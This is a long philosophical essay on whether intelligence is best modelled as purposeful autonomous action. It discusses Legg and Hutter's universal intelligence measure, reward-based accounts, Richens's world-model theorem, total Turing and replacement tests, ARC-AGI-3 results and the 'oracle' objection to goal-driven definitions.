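Legg and Hutter describe a task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who guesses one every time wins 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes her guess.

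The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs from one environment to another. Similarly, dog trainers teach many different tricks with one kind of treat.

An agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, considered as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
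- μ is an environment, considered as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
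- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight.
- Σ means that one multiplies the weight by the expected reward for every environment in E and adds up the results.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's total score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports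 the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little almost anywhere. A program that looks two steps ahead generally scores higher still. For example, it will climb a playground slide for the ride down, while one that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom.

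Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) accepts that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter compare the problem with randomness, which mathematicians define precisely even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, but no test yet measures intelligence as precisely as the mathematics defines it.

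The formula also gives Block's look-up machine a high score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version in which later rewards count for less and less. They show that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the top score by looking up the best agent's early moves in a table, provided that the table covers enough of them. Legg and Hutter had already replied to Block that they "simply do not care" how a machine succeeds. A machine that performed so well would certainly be useful, but this reply doesn't answer Block's question about whether it is intelligent.

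### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The rules of chess take many lines in an ordinary programming language, but only one word in a language with a built-in "chess" command. The choice of reference machine can therefore change the weights, and with them the formula's ranking of agents.

Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, their shortest programs have 1 bit and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2. Agent B expects 0.5 and 0.9. Agent A's score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475, which is higher than agent B's. On a second reference machine, the program lengths and weights are swapped, so agent B scores higher.

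| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

Agent B now wins, although neither agent has changed in any way.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in this formula. One machine can simulate another by running a translation program first, so switching machines lengthens any program by at most a fixed number of bits. For many purposes that difference hardly matters, but here each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. If the translation takes 20 bits, a weight can change by a factor of about a million.

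Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter showed how large it can be if nothing restricts the choice. In their example, an agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores less than 0.001, regardless of what either can do in other environments.

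Leike and Hutter prove that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, even doing nothing, some choice of reference machine gives that rule almost the highest possible score. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the maximum score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another.

A critic could object that nobody would choose such a strange machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory rule for picking out natural machines. Markus Müller tried to find machines that other machines could simulate easily, but his method had no solution. One could instead accept only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

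Mathematics alone can't determine how much each environment should count, but this doesn't refute the claim that intelligence is success at goals in many environments. Schools have the same difficulty when they combine marks in physics and French, and they handle it by deciding what the total is for. A delivery company could rank robots precisely by testing them in towns like those where they will work, but it couldn't claim to have ranked them by intelligence in general.

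### Is reward enough?

Legg and Hutter use reward to measure intelligence. In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton used it to explain where intelligence comes from. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Calderonio, *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible. It has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter, and keep other squirrels from stealing its stores. It needs no separate goal for memory or for understanding its rivals, because each ability helps it to eat. They suggested that people could build general intelligence in the same way, by having a sufficiently powerful learning system maximise a simple reward in a rich enough environment.

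The argument depends on the environment being rich. A bacterium also does better when it finds more food, but it has never needed to plan for winter. So the reward can't explain the squirrel's abilities without the forest, the seasons and the other squirrels. Even if reward is enough in principle, an engineer needs to know which environments and learning methods would produce these abilities in a reasonable time.

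Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" (2022) that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't account for some aspects of intelligence, because people, animals and machines often have several conflicting objectives.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive in three ways, which its owners score out of ten for speed and for safety. Driving recklessly scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, crawling scores 0 and 10, and driving sensibly scores 4 and 4. Most owners would want the robot to drive sensibly. But a weighted average of the two scores is always higher for at least one of the extremes, whatever weights the owners choose. Multiplying the scores would solve this problem, since 4 × 4 is more than 10 × 0. A single number can therefore represent a compromise, but somebody has to choose the right formula in advance.

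Vamplew and colleagues preferred to give the agent a separate reward for each objective. A robot that has learnt separate rewards for speed and safety can adjust more easily when its owners' priorities change. They also thought it dangerous to build a powerful agent that maximises one number, since it might sacrifice anything that number doesn't measure.

Both sides assume that intelligence serves goals, so the dispute does little to weaken the goal-driven model, but it does weaken the argument from precision. If one robot is faster and another is safer, separate scores for speed and safety describe them accurately, but there may be no fact about which robot is better overall.

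### What a capable agent must know

Richens and colleagues have proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learnt what its actions are likely to do, whether or not anybody designed it to. Brooks hoped that robots could behave intelligently without building up a model of the world, but the proof shows that this can work only up to a point.

"World model" now has many meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. Richens and colleagues mean something narrower, an estimate of how likely each next state is when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Their proof makes these assumptions:

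- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the complete state of the environment and has at least two actions to choose from. It always does the same thing when the history and the goal are the same.
- Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
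- The agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent choices and watching what it does. Suppose the delivery robot has to climb an icy ramp and gets to the top on 70% of its attempts. An experimenter gives it two ways to succeed over ten attempts. It can aim to reach the top at most r times or more than r times, and its first move has to show which it has chosen.

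The better choice is "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. A robot that always makes the better choice will therefore switch at 7, which it would do only if its chance of climbing the ramp were between about 64% and 74%. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the experimenter could narrow the range to about one percentage point. By doing the same for every state and action, she could reconstruct the robot's model of its surroundings without looking inside it.

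Real agents make some bad choices, so the theorem limits how wrong the reconstructed probability can be. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the ramp, where P is 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can manage goals of 11 steps gives an estimate within 0.22 of the truth. If it can manage 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.07. Longer goals can make up for a low success rate. An agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, but who can attempt goals of up to 1,001 steps at that rate, gives an estimate within about 0.06.

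Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, though the title of a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), suggests that the result extends further. The result also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem shows that the information is present in an agent's choices, but leaves open whether the agent uses its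 model to plan.

This is the best support so far for the idea that knowledge and successful action are connected. A defender of the goal-driven model can say that a test of broad success also tests knowledge of the world, even if it includes no questions about the world.

The theorem shows that a broadly capable agent must have a world model, but it doesn't show that a system with a world model must be a capable agent. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent might know a great deal about its environment and still fail because it plans badly. They also describe passive oracles as essentially world models. A critic could use the theorem against the goal-driven model by arguing that the knowledge is the intelligence and that achieving goals is only one way of showing it.

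### Whose goals the scores measure

All of these accounts measure success at goals that come from outside the agent. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what earns a reward. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal along with the history. When a machine learns from reward, its designers choose the reward. Calderonio quotes a stricter definition by Andrea Roli and colleagues, which requires a truly general AI to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. An agent could get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure without doing that.

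The scores also don't show who chose the means. Legg and Hutter count anything that turns a history into an action as an agent, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. So a remote-controlled delivery robot gets the same score as one that finds its own way, if both perform equally well. The case for the model is therefore much stronger for "goal-driven" than for "autonomous". To find out whether a robot chose its own subgoals, a tester has to control the help it gets while it works.

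## A Turing-style test of action

Turing's test was limited to conversation, so the interrogator could ask a player how to deliver a parcel but could not give it one to deliver. Later researchers dropped that restriction. Some wanted a machine to do everything people can do, while others tested one task at a time.

### Harnad's total Turing test

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agreed with Turing that a machine's appearance should not count against it. But people don't only exchange messages. They also recognise, pick up, use and describe objects, so Harnad thought the candidate should be a robot. To pass his total Turing test, the robot must be able to do everything that real people do among real objects and people, and nobody should be able to tell its performance from theirs. It doesn't have to match Einstein, since almost no people can.

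Harnad wanted the test to cover everything because engineers can produce a narrow skill in many wrong ways. If physicists had to explain only some movements of some objects, they could invent any number of laws that fit, and most would fail on the next object. Similarly, a program can play chess without working at all as people do, but far fewer designs could also find the kettle and notice that a guest is upset.

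Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities. Someone who has only a dictionary in an unknown language can look up word after word without learning what any of them means. He concluded that some words must get their meaning from interaction with the things they name. The language models that passed the imitation game are evidence against his prediction, because they learnt mostly from text and never handled physical objects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because he imagined a conversation with no time limit and the models passed only in short ones.

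The total test also avoids Searle's objection. In the Chinese Room, Searle does everything the program does and still understands no Chinese. But if the machine has to see, and Searle receives only the signals from its cameras, he isn't doing everything the machine does, so his failure to see doesn't show that the machine can't see. If he does the cameras' job by looking at the objects himself, he does see. Harnad thought no test could guarantee that a robot has a mind, although we have no better evidence about one another's minds than this test would provide.

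A defender of the goal-driven model can accept this limit, because the model concerns intelligence and not experience. The test's difficulty is a bigger problem. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, Robert French compared Turing's typed test to a test of strength in which people must lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody can, so the test can't separate strong people from weak ones. French thought that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous typed test. Machines with neither have now passed short versions of it, but his comparison still fits Harnad's test. A dog would fail it, and so would a robot that could run a hospital but couldn't comfort a child.

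Harnad later arranged such tests in a hierarchy in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. The lowest level, t1, covers "toy" fragments of human ability. T2 is the typed test, T3 adds everything a robot would need to do, and T4 also requires the machine's internal workings to match ours. The delivery robot belongs in t1, so assessing it requires a good test for fragments of ability.

### One task at a time

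The roboticist Michael Zillich proposed a Turing-style test of action in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, a collection edited by Müller and Ayesh (2012). A judge watches a robot do a job such as fetching an object. Either the robot controls itself, or a person steers it remotely and knows only what its sensors detect, which may be only laser and bumper readings. The judge puts obstacles in the way, such as loose cables, glass doors and people who refuse to move. If the judge can't tell who is in control, Zillich would call the self-controlled robot intelligent with respect to that task.

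This is fairer than Turing's game in one way, because the person and the program have the same body and the same information. A weak camera handicaps both. Zillich's test also produces two scores, one for how often the robot completes the task and one for how often judges mistake it for a person. A robot that succeeds fairly often may still fail to pass as a person if it gets stuck next to an obvious way out.

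However, the result depends heavily on the task. One of Zillich's tasks was to drive around at random without hitting anything, and he described an imaginary robot that did this exactly as a human driver would. But driving at random gives a person almost no chance to show intelligence. The test also keeps Turing's emphasis on imitation, so a robot could lose because it found a better route than any human driver would.

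### The replacement test

In Sifakis's replacement test, which he first proposed with David Harel, one system must succeed at a task wherever the system it replaces succeeds. Unlike Turing's test, it doesn't require imitation, and nobody has to guess which system is which.

The tester first specifies a context and a success criterion. The context is the set of conditions in which both systems work, such as the roads, weather and traffic rules for a car. The success criterion determines which outputs count as success for which inputs. System S1 can then replace system S2 if:

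∀t ∈ Dom(x): P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

- t is a test case, and Dom(x) is the set of all possible test cases.
- C[S](t) is what system S does with test case t in context C.
- P is the success criterion, so P(t, C[S](t)) is true when S succeeds.
- ∀ means "for every", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right side".

In words, S1 must succeed in every test case where S2 succeeds. The two systems are equivalent if they succeed in exactly the same cases.

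The imitation game is a special case of this test. The two systems are a machine and a human, the inputs are questions, and P stands for whatever standards the interrogator uses to judge the answers. Sifakis objects that those standards are subjective and that an interrogator may choose questions that favour one side.

Suppose a delivery company tests a human courier and a robot in ten scenarios. A delivery succeeds if the parcel reaches the customer, or someone the customer has chosen, undamaged and on time.

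| Scenario | Courier | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7: ordinary streets, some with roadworks | Succeeds in all seven | Succeeds in all seven |
| 8: a handwritten note asks for delivery next door | Succeeds | Fails |
| 9: thick fog | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10: forty parcels in one round | Fails | Succeeds |

The courier succeeds in eight scenarios and the robot in nine. The robot fails scenario 8, in which the courier succeeds, and the courier fails scenarios 9 and 10, in which the robot succeeds, so neither can replace the other. The replacement test therefore doesn't rank them, whereas a simple count would put the robot first.

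### Whether the demand is too strict

If the ten scenarios are equally common and every failure is equally serious, the company would lose fewer parcels with the robot. But suppose one delivery in five involves a handwritten note, while fog and very large rounds each account for one in fifty. The robot would then fail 20% of the time and the courier 4%. The replacement test doesn't require weighting the scenarios, because success in one can never make up for failure in another.

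That seems excessive when the worst outcome is a late parcel, but much more reasonable if scenario 8 involves a child running into the road. Most people would want the company to fix that fault before using the robot, however well it handled fog.

The formula has a more serious difficulty with chance. Suppose a courier has a 90% chance of success in each of the ten scenarios, and we test whether he could replace himself by comparing his results on Monday with his results on Tuesday. In any one scenario, the chance that he succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that this doesn't happen in any of the ten is 0.91<sup>10</sup>, or about 39%, so he would usually fail to qualify as his own replacement, although his ability hadn't changed.

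A sensible tester would run each kind of scenario many times and require the robot's success rate to be about as high as the courier's in every kind. This would still reveal that the robot can't read notes, without failing it for one unlucky run. Sifakis also expects testers to rely on statistics, because driving has infinitely many possible test cases.

Even the statistical version of the test is difficult when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system meets Sifakis's limit of one failure in a hundred million hours, a tester who chose situations at random would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years of driving. Testers would normally save time by trying the hardest situations and assuming that the system could manage easier ones. Sifakis says that simulations show this assumption is false for AI drivers. An autopilot may handle a difficult situation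 but fail when testers make it easier by removing some of the surrounding vehicles. A high average or a success in a hard case may therefore be weak evidence of how the robot will perform in a new situation.

### What the test leaves to the tester

Sifakis says the replacement test can compare any two systems, "intelligent or not". A new thermostat can replace an old one, and a vending machine can replace a shopkeeper whose only task is selling crisps. Even a brick can replace a robot that never delivers anything, because the formula requires nothing where the old system fails.

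Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence only if the task requires intelligence. Sifakis says the comparison becomes an intelligence test when testers choose tasks that call for human intelligence, such as teaching or writing a text. But a machine may be able to do without intelligence a task that a person needs intelligence to do. For example, a pocket calculator can replace a clerk who multiplies long numbers, and few people would call the calculator intelligent.

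Testing many tasks helps, because one device that could replace a clerk, a courier and a teacher would be much harder to dismiss. Sifakis allows for this. He also thinks it is meaningless to call one system smarter than another without specifying the task, so he expects many kinds of intelligence and no single scale for measuring them.

He argues that look-up machines like Block's threaten a test of physical action less than a test of conversation, because positions and speeds can vary continuously and no table could cover them all. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a robot learns about the world through sensors that produce a finite number of digital readings. A trip of limited length can therefore produce only finitely many sequences of readings, and a table could cover them all, though it would be even more absurdly large than Block's.

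The tester also supplies the goal. P describes a parcel arriving, and the formula doesn't require the robot to be pursuing that result. It doesn't require action in any strong sense either. The oracle could replace a kidney specialist who answers letters from patients, if its answers were correct whenever hers were. A person in an office could also steer the robot through every scenario unless the tester bans this. Such a ban would naturally go in the context, where the tester could specify, for example, that the robot receives no messages after it leaves the depot. The replacement test can therefore include autonomy as a condition, but only if the tester has already decided that it matters.

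### Coelho Mollo's account of intelligent behaviour

Unlike Sifakis, who starts from a task, Coelho Mollo starts from a whole pattern of behaviour. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. He defines all four features in terms of appropriate behaviour. Flexible behaviour, for example, changes appropriately when circumstances change. The "often enough" condition rules out a lucky success, and generality rules out a system that does only one kind of thing, such as recognising objects in pictures.

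Unlike the replacement test, this account requires behaviour to suit goals that the system plausibly has, which may not be the tester's. A rat that ignores a lever because it has just eaten isn't behaving unintelligently, although it fails the experimenter's task.

Coelho Mollo wants a concept that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share, and he sets five requirements for it:

- It should not favour one species.
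- It should not favour living things over machines.
- It should not assume that only one kind of internal mechanism can produce intelligence.
- It should do some work that related concepts don't already do.
- It should stay reasonably close to how scientists use the word.

The first three lead him to define intelligence by behaviour. A definition that required brains or language would exclude some candidates before anyone tested them. He calls the account operational because it specifies what researchers should look for, and he expects it to fail in some unusual cases.

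To meet the fourth requirement, Coelho Mollo separates intelligence from cognition and rationality. He thinks of cognition as the internal processes that help guide behaviour, including perception, memory and fairly rigid routines. The wasp that inspected her burrow forty times had cognition, since she perceived the cricket and found her way back, but her behaviour was too inflexible to be a good sign of intelligence. Rationality requires a system to meet some standard of good reasoning or optimal choice. Deep Blue made rational choices in chess, but he doesn't count it as intelligent because it could only play chess. A person can also be intelligent without being rational, like a gambler who finds ingenious ways to fund a betting system that can't work.

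He leaves open whether every intelligent system has cognition. If cognition requires the kind of self-maintenance found in living things, a computer might be intelligent without having cognition.

These distinctions make the behavioural account more plausible. A scientist who studies how the wasp remembers her burrow can explain why the research matters without calling the wasp intelligent. But the account has trouble with intelligence that doesn't show in behaviour. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Coelho Mollo says that in such cases we need other evidence, such as that people normally behave intelligently or that these patients still have abilities they can't exercise. This answer is sensible for patients but less useful for a new kind of machine that rarely acts, because nobody knows how such machines normally behave.

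### The argument, premise by premise

With these tests in view, the argument for the goal-driven model looks like this:

1. Researchers who study intelligence need an operational criterion for it.
2. The criterion should rest on the behaviour by which people recognise intelligence.
3. That behaviour is purposeful autonomous action.
4. Researchers should therefore model intelligence as purposeful autonomous action.

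Turing's method supports premise 1 because he replaced a disputed question with a procedure that others could carry out. Molina adds that a criterion based on observed behaviour lets researchers evaluate systems without first explaining poorly understood parts of the mind. Coelho Mollo's account shows that the criterion doesn't have to be infallible, so a defender can accept premise 1 without defining intelligence as whatever a particular test measures.

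Turing's remark about the "polite convention" supports premise 2, because we credit other people with thought based on what they do. Block and Maudlin would add that how a system produces its behaviour also matters. Premise 2 can allow for this if "rest on" means that behaviour is the main but not the only evidence.

Turing does not support premise 3, because the behaviour he chose to test was conversation. Someone could accept everything in his paper and conclude that researchers should model intelligence as the ability to hold a conversation. A defender of the goal-driven model therefore has to argue for premise 3 separately.

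*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, like *Universal Intelligence*, connects intelligence with goals. In it, Legg and Hutter argue that without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. This is a good reason to think that a behavioural test must involve some objective. It doesn't show that the objective must be a change in the world outside the conversation, since answering a question correctly is also an objective. It also doesn't show that intelligence is absent when it has no observable consequences, since a mathematician still knows mathematics while asleep.

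Harnad's argument helps more, because we do recognise intelligence in what people do with objects, and a test that excludes this misses important evidence. But he wanted to test action as well as conversation, so his argument can't justify leaving conversation out.

Premise 3 therefore faces a dilemma about the word "action". If it means only physical action, or something close to it, the premise is false, because we often recognise intelligence in what people say. If it includes speech acts such as answering and explaining, the premise is much more plausible, but the oracle then acts whenever it answers a question. To exclude the oracle, a defender would have to argue that it lacks purpose or autonomy, which is hard when it chooses its own steps towards a correct answer.

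We can avoid the dilemma by claiming only that purposeful autonomous action is one important kind of behaviour by which we recognise intelligence. For rats, babies and delivery robots, it is almost the only kind available. This weaker premise justifies using action as a criterion of intelligence, but not as the only one.

Even if purposeful action were the best evidence of intelligence, researchers would also need a reason to base their model of intelligence on it. Litmus paper is a useful test for acids, but chemists don't model acids as things that turn it red. The best available reason for basing the model on purposeful action is that the model is useful, for example in explaining why perception, memory and planning belong together.

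### ARC-AGI-3: a test with no stated goal

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which comes closer to testing the goal-driven claim because players aren't told the goal. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. For example, a player might find that one control moves a square, that touching a certain shape rotates the square, and that the level ends when the square matches a pattern in the corner.

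According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games, though this doesn't mean that every person solves every game. Machines lose marks for taking more actions than people needed. At launch, the scoring squared the ratio of human actions to machine actions, so a machine that took twice as many actions as the human baseline got a quarter of the marks for a level. A score of 1% could therefore mean that a machine solved everything but took ten times as many actions as people did.

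ARC Prize's reports in 2026 gave these results:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, software with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The first score comes from a revision that ARC Prize made in April. In the original version, a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the best score at 0.37%.

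Both September scores come from the same model on the same day. To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, to show it the grid and carry out its moves. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness includes OpenAI's features for managing context, which is roughly the information available to the model when it chooses a move.

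In Sifakis's terms, it is unclear whether those features belong to the system or to the context. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence is never a property of an agent alone but always of an agent in a context, and it leaves out of the context whatever is present across different types of task. This sensibly excludes the air a person breathes, which she needs for chess and for everything else. But we can apply this rule only if we already know what the agent is, which is the point in dispute here. If the agent is the model, 62.7% is the better measure, but 99.9% may be better if the agent is the complete product that a customer uses.

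The harness also makes the oracle harder to classify. Suppose somebody wrote a short program that showed the oracle a game, asked it for the best next move, made the move and asked again. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the combination would explore the game, discover the goal and pursue it. If the combination is intelligent, it is hard to believe the program supplied most of the intelligence.

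Players in ARC-AGI-3 have to discover a goal that the designers set, and they score nothing for pursuing other goals. The test therefore measures how well a system chooses subgoals when it has to find out the final goal. This is the kind of autonomy required to support the claim, and the September results are strong evidence that at least one current system has it in small artificial worlds. They are much weaker evidence about a town, where a robot can't safely learn what a control does by trial and error.

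### What outcomes cannot show

Sifakis has become more interested in the limits of such tests. In 2023 he said that testers can check only what they can observe, and he criticised people who attribute beliefs and intentions to machines. In 2026 he still thinks outcomes can't reveal them, but he argues that we need to know about some of them before we can trust a machine.

Suppose an AI driver goes through a red light. Sifakis points out that it may not know the rule, or it may know the rule and give something else priority. The car does the same thing in both cases. He defines the second kind of failure with a formula:

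does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

Here x is the agent, a is the action, N is the set of rules the agent has stored, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An agent acts irresponsibly if it does something and knows that its rules forbid it. A camera at the junction can confirm what the agent did. To confirm what it knew, Sifakis would inspect its stored knowledge and its reasoning. His architecture would make this possible, but current AI systems mostly don't.

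He applies the same point to versions of the trolley problem, in which a car must hit either one person or several. A car that hits the one person may have turned at random, without detecting that it had an alternative, even if it seems to have chosen the lesser harm.

Sifakis is right about single outcomes, but a tester can learn more from a series of them. The tester could repeat the trolley case with the larger group on the other side. A car that turned at random would hit the larger group about half the time. The tester could also check whether the car runs red lights only when it is carrying an injured passenger, which would suggest that it knows the rule and is making an exception. Courts infer what people knew from their behaviour in much the same way. Such evidence can't prove that a machine or a person knows anything.

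Sifakis says a responsible agent needs not only knowledge but also the ability to bear the consequences of its actions, and that punishing a machine would make no sense. This may be a good reason not to let machines make certain decisions, but not to deny that they are intelligent, since a clever six-year-old isn't legally responsible for what she does either.

Sifakis's example of the driving test is a more direct problem for behavioural criteria. A human learner who passes gets a licence, but he would not license an AI system on the same result. A short test is enough for the learner because we already assume that she understands traffic rules, has some idea of what other drivers intend, and can use her judgement in situations the examiner never tried. We can't assume this about a machine, so it would have to show these abilities in many more situations.

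## The objection that intelligence is more general

Critics of the goal-driven model think that intelligence consists of what a system understands and can work out, and that pursuing goals is only one use for it. They think it resembles the understanding that a driving examiner assumes a learner already has.

### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the title question of their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which Maudlin and Vannacci criticised. They admit that language models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

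Chen and colleagues start from examples such as Einstein, aliens and oracles rather than a strict definition. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. As Erika Johnson reports for UC San Diego, the article sorts the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the second tier. People can set every task in the first two tiers, so a system could reach the second without ever deciding what to work on.

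The objection is strong provided the oracle works out its answers. An oracle that only retrieved them would be Block's look-up machine. Suppose somebody asks the oracle how to get forty parcels across a flooded town by noon. It describes a better plan than the delivery robot could make, and it can also explain what to do if a bridge closes. It can know everything the robot knows about reaching goals. Giving it wheels and a standing order to deliver parcels would make it more useful, but it is hard to see how that would make it more intelligent.

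### Replies to the article

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that the article hardly argues for this conclusion. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires transferring knowledge between fields, forming new goals in new situations, and pursuing those goals adaptively. If so, the alien, the brain in the vat, and the oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

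Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the article first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the requirement of a body as an anthropocentric bias, even though some of those tasks involve moving about. One can make the same complaint about goals, since deciding what to do with a free afternoon or a career seems to be a cognitive task that people do all the time.

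But the oracle could do much of this task. If a nurse described her situation and asked what she should aim for, it could compare possible goals and recommend one. Conner's requirement therefore covers two abilities, working out which goal suits a situation and adopting that goal. Only the second is clearly beyond the oracle, and he would need a reason to count it as part of intelligence rather than as part of wanting things.

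Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the original standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI) included "autonomous goal-directed behavior". They argue that language models fall short because they lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct the results. They may be right about what the term first meant. But Legg and Hutter, whom they cite for the original meaning, let the environment supply the goal. Founders of a field can also decide what to build without settling what intelligence requires, just as early aircraft designers wanted to carry people even though flying doesn't require passengers.

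Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the article's conclusion to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on how a system functions rather than what it is made of. Defenders of the goal-driven model can't make much use of this criticism, because they also judge systems by what they do. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* compares language models to calculators for words and denies that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. But a machine that answered every question correctly, including questions about how to pick up a cup, would be much harder to dismiss than one that wrote fluent sonnets.

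Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, completely rejects the article's conclusion, but his reasons don't support the goal-driven model. He suggests that the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He doesn't mention goals in this account. Feser thinks computers only simulate these capacities, because they respond to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. On his account, a being that really had these capacities but never acted would still be intelligent.

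Feser also distinguishes a thing's essence from features that follow from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water has these features too, so they aren't the essence of water. He uses the distinction against definitions of intelligence that list abilities such as mathematics, and a critic can also use it against definitions based on pursuing goals. People who understand their surroundings usually pursue their goals well because they understand them, so intelligence and successful action would nearly always occur together without being the same thing.

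### Minds that never act

The oracle at least produces answers. Philosophers have imagined minds that give observers even less to go on.

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that being in pain is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. He imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain as sharply as anyone else and may calmly say so, but who suppress every other sign of it, such as wincing or groaning, for reasons they consider important. He then imagined people who won't even admit to being in pain.

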